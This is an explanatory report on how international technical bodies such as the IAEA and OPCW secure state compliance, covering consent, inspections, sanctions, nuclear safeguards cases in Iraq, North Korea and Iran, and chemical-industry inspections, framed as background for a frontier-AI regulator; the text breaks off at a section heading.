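# Compliance and enforcement in international technical regulatory bodies, and how a frontier-AI regulator would compare

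## How international bodies get states to comply

A technical body is an international organisation or committee with a mandate to set and oversee rules in one technical field. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects chemical plants, and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the International Maritime Organization (IMO) set safety rules for aircraft and ships. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) writes standards against money laundering, and the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision sets how much capital banks should hold against losses. Under the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments phase out gases that destroy the ozone layer. Proposals from 2026 would add a global regulator for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose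 AI models at a given time.

Almost none of these bodies can force a state to do anything. They have no police or troops, and a government can usually turn away their inspectors or withdraw from the body. A rule's effect on a state's behavior therefore depends on whether the state agreed to it, whether anyone can detect a breach, and what happens to the state after one.

### Consent

International law starts from the principle that a state takes on legal duties only by agreeing to them. Under Article 26 of the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a treaty binds its parties, who must perform it in good faith. Under Articles 34 and 35, it creates no obligation for an outside state unless that state expressly accepts the obligation in writing. Even an amendment binds only the parties that accept it, unless the treaty provides otherwise. The main exception to this principle of consent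 is that a treaty rule can come to bind outsiders once states recognise it as customary law.

Technical fields change too fast for states to ratify every rule change, so treaty drafters have found ways to get consent in advance. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) describes treaties that let the parties adopt technical regulations by vote, usually with a special majority. These regulations bind all parties, though often with a right to opt out. ICAO has this power over aviation safety. The UN Security Council can go further and bind all UN members, but only because they accepted that power when they joined.

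FATF and the Basel Committee have no treaty. Their members agree on a standard, and a country consents by writing it into its own law. Gustafsson notes in *Compliance and Membership Value in International Economic Law* (2017) that agreements between regulators often resemble treaties in content, although the officials who make them have no power to create international law.

### Finding out

The cheapest way to learn whether a state complies is to ask it, but self-reporting has a poor record. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, only about half of its members had fully reported their consumption of the main ozone-destroying chemicals, as the treaty required. Most of the rest were developing countries that, according to Chayes and Chayes, could not produce the figures without technical help. Other states submit false reports. Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness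 in International Regulatory Cooperation*, cites evidence that the Soviet Union systematically falsified its whale catch figures to appear within its quota.

In a state audit, reviewers from the international body examine whether a government regulates its own firms to the international standard. ICAO's auditors, for example, review the national aviation authority rather than the airlines. In an on-site inspection, the body's staff visit a facility to check what the state has declared. The chemical weapons treaty also allows challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to any site at another state's request.

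Few treaties go that far. Xinyuan Dai, who compares how treaty organisations gather information, contrasts the inspections under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty with human rights treaties, most of which have none. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance*, a paper that draws health policy lessons from other treaties, offers one explanation: every state has an interest in whether any single state disarms, but governments have no comparable stake in each other's human rights records.

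Inspectors may also learn the inspected state's military or commercial secrets. The United States had long demanded almost unlimited on-site inspection for arms control, but it drew back when the Soviet Union agreed to this in 1987. Sometimes a better choice of rule makes intrusive inspection unnecessary. A port official cannot tell how much oil a tanker discharged at sea but can see whether it has separate tanks for ballast water. After the IMO began to require such tanks in 1978, compliance came close to 100 percent.

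### Consequences

A body can withdraw membership rights and benefits, such as votes, funding or technical help. It can also list a state, which means publicly naming it as deficient so that other states, banks or customers treat it with more caution. A few bodies, including the IAEA, can refer a case to the Security Council, which has the legal power to impose sanctions, although any of its five permanent members can veto them.

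The heaviest penalties often come from outside the body. In a market-access sanction, other states or firms refuse trade, landing rights, port entry, finance or supplies. Chayes and Chayes report that, after years of fruitless exhortation in the International Whaling Commission, Japan accepted a temporary moratorium on whaling when the United States threatened trade sanctions.

In most of these cases, states join and comply for what Gustafsson calls membership value, which consists of the agreement's stated aim plus side benefits such as reputation, easier coordination, a say in decisions and global standing. An institution that cannot use force can still shut a state out of those benefits. It can attach conditions to them, rate the state as a higher risk, withdraw them reciprocally or impose a penalty.

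Some benefits are hard to withhold in response to a breach. A country can respond to a broken tariff promise by raising its own tariffs, but as Raustiala points out, countries rarely respond to a neighbour's pollution by polluting more, because the people who object to the breach also object to the damage pollution causes.

### Help or punishment

Scholars disagree about how much the threat of punishment matters. The managerial school, whose best-known members are Chayes and Chayes, assumes that states tend to keep their agreements. Chayes and Chayes concede that nobody can prove or disprove this assumption. They argue that governments lack the time to recalculate the costs and benefits of every rule, so officials follow the rules by default. They add that a state chose to join the treaty and helped to write it, and that officials, like other people, mostly feel bound by law.

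Chayes and Chayes argue that when states fall short, it is usually for reasons other than defiance. The text may be ambiguous enough for both sides to argue in good faith. The government may lack the money, engineers or administrators to control its own firms. Or the change may take years, so a state that is still making it can appear to be in breach. Sanctions solve none of these problems, and they are expensive and hard to organise. Chayes and Chayes prefer better ways to settle disputes, technical and financial help, and openness about what each state is doing. Day to day, other governments rely on persuasion. They ask the state to explain itself and address its excuses one at a time, until a wilful violator has none left.

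Their main example is a Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, some 700 kilometres inside the border, where the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not allow it. The Soviet government defended it for years as a space-tracking station, then admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar. The treaty survived throughout. But the United States had also tied progress on future arms agreements to the outcome, which looks much like a sanction.

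The enforcement school accepts that compliance is high but denies that this proves much. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) imagine a school board member who compares orchestras in two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals by 75 percent. Both orchestras make few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, overlooking the possibility that the under-rehearsed players chose easier music. States likewise choose which treaties to write, and they seldom write ones they expect to break. Compliance figures don't measure depth of cooperation, which is how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

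As an agreement gets deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of cooperating. In the paper's worked example, two countries with tariffs of 100 percent agree to cut them. Each threatens to suspend the deal for a number of periods if the other cheats. A cut of 5 percent needs a threat to suspend the deal for only two periods, but even a threat to suspend it forever can't support a cut of more than about 37 percent.

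Downs and colleagues also cite historical cases that the managerial account explains poorly. A Japanese and an Italian cruiser each exceeded their announced size by 20 percent under the 1920s Washington naval treaty, and neither vague wording nor a lack of shipyards explains that. When the members of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) took on deeper commitments in the 1990s, they also made retaliation against violators nearly automatic. The arms treaties from the end of the Cold War are harder for this school to explain, since one of them cut strategic nuclear delivery vehicles by about 30 percent without any provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues answer that the Soviet system was disappearing anyway, so the cuts were shallower than they look. That may be right, but it shows how much their argument depends on a guess about what states would have done without the treaties.

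In a broader test, *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 224 studies of treaties and pooled the results of the 82 better ones. It found that treaties mostly failed, except those on trade and finance and those with enforcement mechanisms. This favours the enforcement school, but governments may accept enforcement mainly where they already want the treaty to work. If so, the success credited to enforcement would be due to that motive.

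Technical help suits governments that lack trained inspectors, and threats suit governments that profit from cheating, because neither remedy fixes the other problem. In practice, it is hard to tell which problem a government has.

### Compliance and effectiveness

Raustiala distinguishes compliance, which is a match between behaviour and a rule, from effectiveness, which is the degree to which the rule brings about the change in behaviour that its makers wanted. Compliance can be high even when a rule has little effect. For most of the whaling treaties' history, governments set the total quota at roughly what whalers wanted to catch. Recorded compliance was nearly perfect, but the whale population crashed. In the 1990s the former Soviet states met many of their environmental commitments because their factories had stopped working.

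A rule can also change behavior when people fail to comply with it. Los Angeles has failed for decades to meet American air quality standards, yet the number of days on which it exceeded the ozone limit fell from as many as 180 a year in the late 1980s to an estimated 60 or fewer in 1999. Drivers routinely break speed limits, but when Montana replaced its daytime limit with a rule to drive reasonably, the share of motorists driving above 80 miles an hour rose from 2 to 5 percent, so the old limit had evidently restrained some drivers.

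High compliance is even harder to interpret between states than within them, because governments that must all agree on a standard can choose one they already meet. Some rules also need little enforcement because each state gains by doing what the others do. This is true of much of international aviation, as it is of driving on one side of the road. High compliance with such a rule is weak evidence of how well states would comply with a rule from the same body that they wanted to break.

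### A model of joining and obeying

Some arithmetic helps to show how detection, sanctions and membership pull against each other. Suppose that a state gains G by secretly breaking a rule, that inspectors catch a breach with probability p, and that a state they catch loses S. The state obeys if

p × S > G

If a state gains 10 (in any unit) from a violation and has a 20 percent chance of being detected, the sanction must exceed 50 to deter it. If the chance of detection is 50 percent, a sanction above 20 is enough.

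The state must also want to belong. Let B be the value of membership to a state that follows the rules, after the cost of following them, and count staying out as zero. If inspectors never made mistakes, an honest state would join whenever B was above zero, however harsh the sanction. But suppose they wrongly accuse an honest state with probability q. It then joins only if

B > q × S

and the condition for obeying becomes (p − q) × S > G, because honesty no longer guarantees safety. With a gain of 10 and a false-accusation rate of 5 percent, the numbers are these:

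| Chance of detection | Sanction needed to deter cheating | Average loss to an honest member |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | above 66.7 | above 3.3 |
| 50 percent | above 22.2 | above 1.1 |

Consider a state that values membership at 3 and will join only if the sanction is below 60. At 20 percent detection, deterring cheating requires a sanction of almost 67, which would keep the state out. At 50 percent, any sanction between about 22 and 60 deters cheating and still leaves the state willing to join. Raising the sanction to 100 would drive the state away, but better detection would not, provided that false accusations do not rise with it. If inspectors caught more cheats only by accusing more readily, and q rose to 15 percent, the sanction would have to exceed 28.6 to deter cheating. An honest member would then lose more than 4.3 on average, which is more than the state values membership,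 so it would stay out.

A body whose only sanction is expulsion faces a tighter limit, because it can take away only the value of membership. Even with a 50 percent chance of detection, expulsion in this example deters only states that value membership at more than about 22. Market-access sanctions are not limited in this way, because other states and firms impose them. They can also push governments to join: if foreign banks charge outsiders more, a government may join a body it dislikes.

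The model treats a state as a single actor making one calculated decision, but Chayes and Chayes think governments don't work that way. It also assumes that the state is able to comply. If a state can't comply, a larger S only gives it more reason to leave.

### Distance from the core

B and S are not the same for every state. The core members of a body are the states that founded it, fund it, write most of its rules or hold the market or power on which its enforcement rests. Distance is how far another state is from that core, in any of four senses:

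- membership: whether the state belongs to the body and has a say in its rules;
- market dependence: how much it needs the core's trade, banks, ports or technology, with low dependence counting as great distance;
- political alignment: how close its government is to those of the core;
- administrative capacity: whether it has the officials, laboratories and money to do what the rules require.

The hypothesis is that a body has less influence over states that are more distant from its core. Outsiders have not consented to its rules, states that trade little with the core have little to lose by not complying, hostile governments may refuse inspectors, and poor ones may lack the means to comply.

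A small country outside a body may, however, depend so heavily on the core members' banks that it follows rules it never voted on, and Downs and colleagues observe that sanctions usually work better against economically vulnerable and politically weak countries. Core members also sometimes break the rules. The GATT violations that Downs and colleagues list include European payments to oilseed producers, American limits on sugar, Japanese restrictions on beef and Canadian restrictions on salmon. Rich countries were also often the main offenders under the fisheries agreements.

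Core members tend to write rules that resemble what they already do, which also complicates any test of the hypothesis. They would comply more than distant states even if the body influenced nobody, so a fair comparison has to look at how much each state changed its practices.

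## Nuclear safeguards and the IAEA

In the nuclear field, the core members wrote a rule that binds mainly other states. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other party promises never to acquire nuclear weapons, and in exchange gets access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the five to negotiate towards disarmament. The IAEA uses checks called safeguards to verify that these states keep their promise, and people who design frontier-AI regulators often take safeguards as a model.

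IAEA inspectors check nuclear material, but they do not guard it and cannot stop anyone from taking it. Checking is feasible because every nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make and which inspectors can weigh and measure.

### Layers of consent

Article III of the NPT obliges each non-nuclear-weapon state to conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. This agreement, rather than the treaty itself, gives inspectors access to the country, and it covers all the nuclear material in the state's peaceful activities. The state declares the material and the agency checks the declaration, but inspectors get routine access only to agreed points at declared sites. If the agency thinks it has too little information, it can request a special inspection elsewhere. Its Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states, can legally oblige the state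 to allow the inspection by declaring it essential and urgent, but the agency has almost never used this power.

The third layer, the Additional Protocol, is voluntary. The Board approved its model text in 1997. A state that accepts it also reports on uranium mines and on work that involves no nuclear material, such as making parts for centrifuges. Inspectors can then visit places outside the declared sites, usually on 24 hours' notice, and take swabs for traces of uranium or plutonium.

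Under a comprehensive agreement alone, the agency concludes each year only that a state's declared material stayed in peaceful use. The extra access under the protocol lets it also conclude that the state has no hidden material, though the evaluation often takes years. The *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (EEAS, 2026) counted 75 states with this broader conclusion for 2025 and another 63 that had accepted the protocol but were still under evaluation.

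States with little or no nuclear material can sign a small quantities protocol, which suspends most of the inspection rules. The Board decided in 2005 that the original version suspended too many of them, and the agency now refuses to draw any conclusion about states that still use it. Fifteen states still used it in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

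### Counting the material

The method resembles a bank audit. A state divides its nuclear sites into accounting areas and reports the opening stock of each one, everything that enters or leaves, and the result of a physical stocktaking, usually once a year. It also sends the agency the design of each plant, so that inspectors know where material could leave the building. The inspectors then work out a balance:

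material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

A plant that starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 120 kg and ships 100 kg should have 520 kg left. If the stocktaking finds 518 kg, 2 kg are unaccounted for. The gap may be due to theft, measurement error or residue in the pipes. A store of sealed cans should have no gap, but a large plant that dissolves spent fuel always has one. If such a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and its measurements are off by 1 percent, the error is 80 kg, enough for about ten bombs. A state could take enough material for a bomb and attribute the loss to measurement error.

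Inspectors rely on seals and cameras between visits. A seal shows whether someone has opened a container, though it does not keep anyone out. If the seal is intact, inspectors can accept it without measuring the contents again. On site, they compare the plant's records with the state's reports, count items, measure radiation and send samples to a laboratory. They also check that the building still matches its design. NTI's *Understanding IAEA Safeguards*, a tutorial by an American non-profit, distinguishes routine inspections, which check the state's regular declarations, from ad hoc inspections, which check its first report and any changes since.

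Inspectors have to assume that the operator may be trying to fool them. The IAEA's safeguards glossary lists tricks such as false records, dummy fuel rods in place of real ones, and material borrowed from another site for the day of the inspection. Inspectors sometimes check several sites at once to detect such borrowing.

### How often to check a plutonium store

The agency plans its checks around two numbers. A significant quantity is the approximate amount of material from which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in production. Conversion time is how long the state would need to turn the material into metal bomb parts. For uranium, both depend on enrichment, which is the share of the isotope uranium-235. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent and weapons use about 90 percent. Above 20 percent the agency classes it as highly enriched. The glossary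 gives these values:

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| Pure plutonium oxide | 8 kg | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Uranium enriched below 20 percent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

Suppose a state stores 400 kg of plutonium oxide in 200 cans of 2 kg each. Four cans make a significant quantity. If inspectors came once a year, the state could remove four cans the day after a visit and have bomb parts within three weeks, more than eleven months before inspectors counted the cans again. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the planning rule that detection time should roughly match conversion time. In a letter to Iran, the IAEA (2025)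 said its goal was to detect the loss of a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within one month. Separated plutonium is in the same class, so the store needs about twelve checks a year.

Even monthly inspections can be too slow, because a state that takes the cans the day after one inspection and makes its bomb parts in three weeks will finish before the next. The rule compensates by assuming the worst case, in which the state already has a secret conversion plant, has practised on substitute material and has built the non-nuclear parts of the weapon. A state that still had any of this to do would need longer, and inspectors would probably catch it in time.

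Inspectors can measure a random sample of the cans instead of all of them. If four of the 200 are missing or contain something else, measuring 32 gives an even chance of finding at least one of the four, and measuring 87 gives a 90 percent chance. This chance is the detection probability p in the earlier model of joining and obeying, and raising it takes more of the agency's staff time.

### A year of inspections

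The agency carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). It also maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, verified more than 24,000 seals and bought more than 2,800 commercial satellite images. News' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026) reports that Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, told the Security Council that inspectors had spent more than 14,000 days in the field at more than 1,400 sites and had drawn conclusions for 179 states. That is an average of fewer than 40 inspectors in the field worldwide each day.

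The agency employs roughly 2,500 people, of whom only a few hundred are inspectors. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) sets the regular budget for 2026 at €442.1 million, including €171.4 million for nuclear verification. Member states held the total at its 2025 level, with no allowance for inflation. The amount of material under safeguards has kept growing, but the number of field verifications has hardly changed since 2018, when it was 3,011, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*.

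### From a finding to the Security Council

When inspectors find a problem they cannot resolve, the director general reports it to the Board, which votes on whether the state is in non-compliance. Under Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute, the Board "shall report" such a finding to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026) points out that the Board still has considerable discretion over what counts as non-compliance and how long it waits to report it.

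The agency's own penalties are weak. It can cut off technical help, ask for the return of equipment and suspend a state's membership rights. A government that has decided to build a bomb has already accepted much larger losses.

The Security Council needs nine of its fifteen votes and no veto to order sanctions or authorise force. The five members with a veto are also the five recognised nuclear powers, so each can block action against itself or any state it chooses to protect. Procedural votes are exempt from the veto, so the Council can still discuss a case when a permanent member blocks action on it.

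### Iraq

Iraq had a comprehensive agreement from 1972, and in the 1980s inspectors regularly found its declared material in place at the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council ordered it to let inspectors go anywhere. The inspectors discovered a secret programme to enrich uranium, which had employed thousands of people. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings near the ones they had been visiting. In June 1991, when inspectors tried to photograph trucks carrying away enrichment equipment, Iraqi soldiers fired over their heads.

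The accounts of Iraq's declared material had been accurate, but the secret programme had its own uranium. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also planned to seize the declared, highly enriched fuel of its research reactors and extract enough uranium for one bomb before the inspectors returned. The Gulf War interrupted the work.

The Board found Iraq in non-compliance in July 1991. Enforcement was unusually easy because the Security Council had already imposed sanctions over Kuwait and a military coalition had just defeated Iraq. The agency then reformed its methods. The Board confirmed in 1992 that special inspections could extend to undeclared sites, and it required states to submit designs as soon as they decided to build a plant. Negotiations on wider access led to the Additional Protocol.

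Twelve years later, inspectors in Iraq reported finding no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The United States invaded anyway, and its own search teams later found no such evidence either.

### North Korea

North Korea was the first major test of the reformed system. In 1992 it declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. The mix of isotopes in inspectors' samples suggested several operations over about three years, so the country probably had more plutonium than it admitted. American satellite photographs showed two sites that looked like hidden stores of nuclear waste. In February 1993 the agency demanded a special inspection of both. North Korea refused, saying they were military sites, and in March announced that it would leave the NPT, which allows a party to withdraw on three months' notice.

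The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council in April. China opposed sanctions, and the Council only asked North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal. The United States then negotiated directly with North Korea, which suspended its withdrawal and in 1994 agreed to freeze its plutonium production under IAEA monitoring in return for fuel oil and two power reactors.

The agreement broke down in 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of enriching uranium in secret. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, announced its withdrawal from the NPT again in January 2003 and extracted plutonium from the spent fuel the inspectors had been watching. The Council imposed sanctions only after North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006. Inspectors returned for limited monitoring from 2007 to 2009 but have not been back since. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN expert panel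 that tracked breaches of the sanctions. The IAEA's *Safeguards in 2025* still lists readiness to return "if and when requested" among the agency's aims.

The IAEA caught the false declaration within months, at a plant where it had little previous experience. But it had no penalty large enough to matter and no way to stop a state from leaving.

### Iran

Iran's case illustrates each stage of the enforcement process, and it reached the Security Council twice, with very different results. Iran's safeguards agreement dates from 1974. In 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed an enrichment plant under construction at Natanz. Under pressure, Iran signed the Additional Protocol in 2003 and applied it for about two years, but never ratified it. The IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and reported it to the Council early in 2006. With the agreement of all five permanent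 members, the Council passed six resolutions between 2006 and 2010, ordering Iran to stop enriching uranium and adding sanctions when it refused.

In the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent and to accept much closer inspection in return for relief from sanctions. The deal also kept any permanent member of the Security Council from using its veto to protect Iran from renewed sanctions. If a party complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted, which any permanent member could veto.

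The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran began to exceed them in 2019. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol, and soon afterwards it began enriching uranium to 60 percent, which is close to weapons grade.

On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in non-compliance. It cited Iran's failure over years to explain traces of uranium at undeclared locations, but did not accuse Iran of building a bomb. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined the attack on 22 June. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

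According to the IAEA's June 2026 report to the Board, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent when the attacks began. The agency had itself verified all but 8 kg. The stock contained about 265 kg of uranium-235. The IAEA's significant quantity is 25 kg, so this is enough for ten weapons if Iran enriches it further. The agency aims to check such material every month but has not seen this stock since the attacks began.

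Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed on a procedure for new inspections in Cairo on 9 September 2025. But Britain, France and Germany had already started the 30-day process for restoring UN sanctions, which returned on 28 September (Arms Control Association, *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*, 2025). Iran said it would suspend the Cairo agreement, and formally ended it in November, on the day the Board passed another resolution critical of Iran. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and the agency stopped its work in the country for a second time.

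Even then the Board hesitated to use its remaining power, which was to report Iran to the Security Council. *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), by France, Germany, Britain and the United States, lists five meetings between June 2025 and June 2026 at which the Board put off the report to give Iran more time. The Board voted for the report on 9 September 2026 by 23 to 3, with Russia, China and Niger against and eight abstentions. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the step "an exercise in futility" because Russia and China would block any action that followed (Khaleej Times, *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'*, 2026).

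They did so within days. *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (Global Issues, 2026) reported that Russia and China that month vetoed an American-backed panel of experts to monitor the restored sanctions. The 2015 procedure had brought the sanctions back despite their veto power, but it had not provided anyone to monitor them. On 27 October Russia and China also voted against holding a meeting on Iran. The Council met anyway because that vote was procedural, but it could do little more than hear Grossi.

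By mid-November 2026 Iran was giving inspectors access only to the Bushehr nuclear power plant, although 13 of its 22 declared facilities had escaped damage in June 2025. Inspectors had not seen the bombed enrichment sites for more than sixteen months. The agency does not know exactly where a new enrichment plant at Isfahan is, because Iran declared it just before the first attack and the attack prevented the planned visit. Grossi told the Council that satellite images showed no sign of repairs at the bombed sites, but that "nothing replaces access", according to Arab News' *No sign Iran is rebuilding nuclear sites* (2026).

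Iran argues that the attacks have made normal inspections legally untenable and physically impractical. Its deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said on 15 November that inspectors would not return to the damaged sites until the war had ended for good and Iran's conditions were met. He suggested that the request for access was probably meant to find out how well American weapons had worked, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). The agency replies that no state may suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances, though it concedes that the attacks created an unprecedented situation. A few days earlier, it had proposed small technical steps towards a return, as Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* (2026) reported.

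Iran's objection to inspections of bombed sites is plausible, since an inspector's report on the damage would be useful to anyone who might attack again. But it doesn't explain why Iran also bars inspectors from undamaged sites.

### States outside or exempt

India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT. India and Pakistan have tested nuclear weapons, and Israel almost certainly has them but does not say so. Each has agreements with the IAEA, often because a foreign seller insisted on them, but these cover only particular facilities and supplies. Inspectors can confirm that an imported reactor is in peaceful use while the same government makes plutonium for bombs at a plant they are not allowed to enter.

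India accepted more safeguards in exchange for nuclear trade than it had through diplomacy. For decades, most suppliers refused to sell it reactors or uranium. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, exempted India from its ban after India agreed to separate its civilian plants from its military ones and put the civilian ones under safeguards. India later brought a limited version of the Additional Protocol into force, but it kept its weapons and military plants. Critics said the exemption rewarded a state for staying outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

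The five recognised nuclear powers have voluntary agreements under which they offer some civilian sites for inspection, and the agency chooses a few to visit. They can also withdraw material from safeguards, so inspectors learn nothing there about their weapons programmes. The agreements were mainly a political gesture in response to complaints in the 1960s from West Germany, Japan and other industrial states that inspections would burden their nuclear companies and spare their American and British competitors.

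### Did safeguards fail?

Critics of safeguards can easily draw on these histories. Iraq ran a large secret programme beside inspected buildings, North Korea built a bomb, and nobody outside Iran knows for certain where 440 kg of highly enriched uranium is. Defenders usually reply that the agency's job is to detect and report, and that enforcement belongs to states. France, Germany, Britain and the United States made this argument in September 2026, when they told the Board that Grossi's staff "have done their job" and that it was time for the Board to do the same.

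The defence is strong for North Korea. The agency exposed the country's false declaration ten years before its final withdrawal and more than thirteen years before its first nuclear test, so governments had plenty of warning. The defence also holds for Iran after 2003, when inspectors tracked the enriched uranium almost to the kilogram until the bombing began.

IAEA inspectors missed Iraq's nuclear weapons programme before 1991. Outsiders also found Iran's Natanz site before the agency did, as well as the reactor that Syria was secretly building when Israel bombed it in 2007. The Additional Protocol was supposed to fill this gap, but a government with something to hide can decline it, as Syria did, or stop applying it, as Iran did. To find hidden sites, the agency still depends heavily on intelligence from a few powerful member states, which have their own reasons for sharing or withholding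 it.

Detection and enforcement are also harder to separate than the defence implies. Bombing Iran's plants, a form of enforcement, destroyed much of the country's capacity to enrich uranium but also ended the inspections that had tracked its enriched stock. The United States had earlier weakened Iran's reasons for accepting close inspection when it restored its sanctions in 2018, while Iran was keeping to the deal.

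Deterrence is the hardest part to judge, because a government that decides against a bomb for fear of inspectors rarely announces it. Of all the states that joined the NPT, only North Korea has gone on to build a nuclear weapon. Safeguards are not the only reason, since many of these governments never wanted a bomb and others relied on American protection. The behavior of states that cheated is better evidence. Iraq had enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb in its declared reactor fuel, but it spent years and a great deal of money on an enrichment method that the United States had abandoned after the Second World War. It moved to take the fuel only when it expected a war. North Korea did not turn its IAEA-monitored spent fuel into bomb material until it had expelled the inspectors.

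## Chemical weapons inspections and the OPCW

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans chemical weapons for every member and, unlike the NPT, exempts no great powers. The OPCW, in The Hague, has overseen the ban since the treaty took effect in 1997. The treaty had 193 members at the end of 2025, according to SIPRI's *Chemical weapons and security threats*. Only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan were not members.

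Many ingredients of chemical weapons are also used to make plastics, pesticides, inks and medicines, so OPCW inspectors cannot track just one or two scarce materials, as IAEA inspectors do. For the same reason, the Chemical Weapons Convention defines a chemical weapon by its purpose. Chlorine is legal when it is used to clean drinking water, but it is a banned weapon if a helicopter crew drops it on a town.

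### Stockpiles and factories

A government that joins the treaty must declare its chemical weapons and any plants that have made them since 1946, then destroy them while inspectors watch. Members declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents, according to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025). The United States destroyed the last of these in July 2023, eleven years after the treaty's final deadline, which Russia had also missed. The other members asked both countries for regular progress reports and imposed no penalty. This was the managerial approach that Chayes and Chayes recommend, and it worked, though neither government was trying to keep its declared weapons.

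With the declared stockpiles gone, the inspectors' attention has shifted to civilian industry. The treaty sorts the chemicals of most concern into three lists, called schedules. It also covers large plants that make ordinary organic chemicals, because some of them could switch to making weapons. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) gives the number of inspections in each group:

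| Group | Examples | Inspections in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: little or no peaceful use | sarin, VX, mustard gas, ricin | 11 |
| Schedule 2: limited commercial use | thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both ink and mustard gas | 49 |
| Schedule 3: large-scale commercial use | phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | 10 |
| Other chemical plants | plants making over 200 tonnes of organic chemicals a year | 130 |

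Firms that handle more than a threshold amount report it to their own government, which passes the figures to the OPCW. Inspectors then visit some of the declared plants, compare the equipment and records with the declaration, and look for signs of undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals. They seldom take samples for analysis, and the OPCW planned only six missions with sampling for 2025. The 200 inspections that year took place in 39 countries. The OPCW planned 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027, but its director-general at the time, Fernando Arias, warned in March 2026 that travel costs and insecurity might prevent it from meeting the 2026 target.

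The system depends on governments being able to make their firms report, but 62 members have only part of the necessary legislation or none, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025). The treaty gives countries with a chemical industry a commercial reason to belong, because members may not sell Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 chemicals to non-members.

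A clean record in these inspections is weak evidence that they deter anyone. A pesticide maker has nothing to gain from making nerve gas, and a government that wanted nerve gas would probably make it at an undeclared plant.

### Managed access

A chemical company may have good reasons to keep inspectors away from its recipes, catalysts and customer lists. Under managed access, the inspectors and the host government negotiate what the inspectors will see. The government may hide things unrelated to chemical weapons, but it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' questions another way.

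The treaty's verification annex lists the permitted measures in *Part X. Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, which the Federation of American Scientists publishes. Site staff may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers or, in exceptional cases, admit only one inspector to a room. They may also limit sample analysis to whether scheduled chemicals or their breakdown products are present, so that inspectors can establish that a tank held no nerve agent without learning what it did hold.

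A host may also limit how many buildings inspectors enter, provided that the inspectors choose which ones. Suppose a site has 20 buildings and the inspectors may enter five. If the evidence is in one building, they have a 25 percent chance of choosing it. If it is spread over two, they have about a 45 percent chance of entering at least one, which rises to 76 percent if they may enter ten buildings.

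British officials tested such methods in trial inspections of their own government's sites. They concluded that no building was too sensitive for some form of access, according to the workshop proceedings edited by Tucker (2002), *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*. They also found that hosts were sometimes so helpful that inspectors suspected they were being led.

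The treaty forbids a host from using managed access to hide a violation, but inspectors cannot see what the host has covered. If the host offers no convincing alternative, they can only report how much access they got.

### A challenge inspection, step by step

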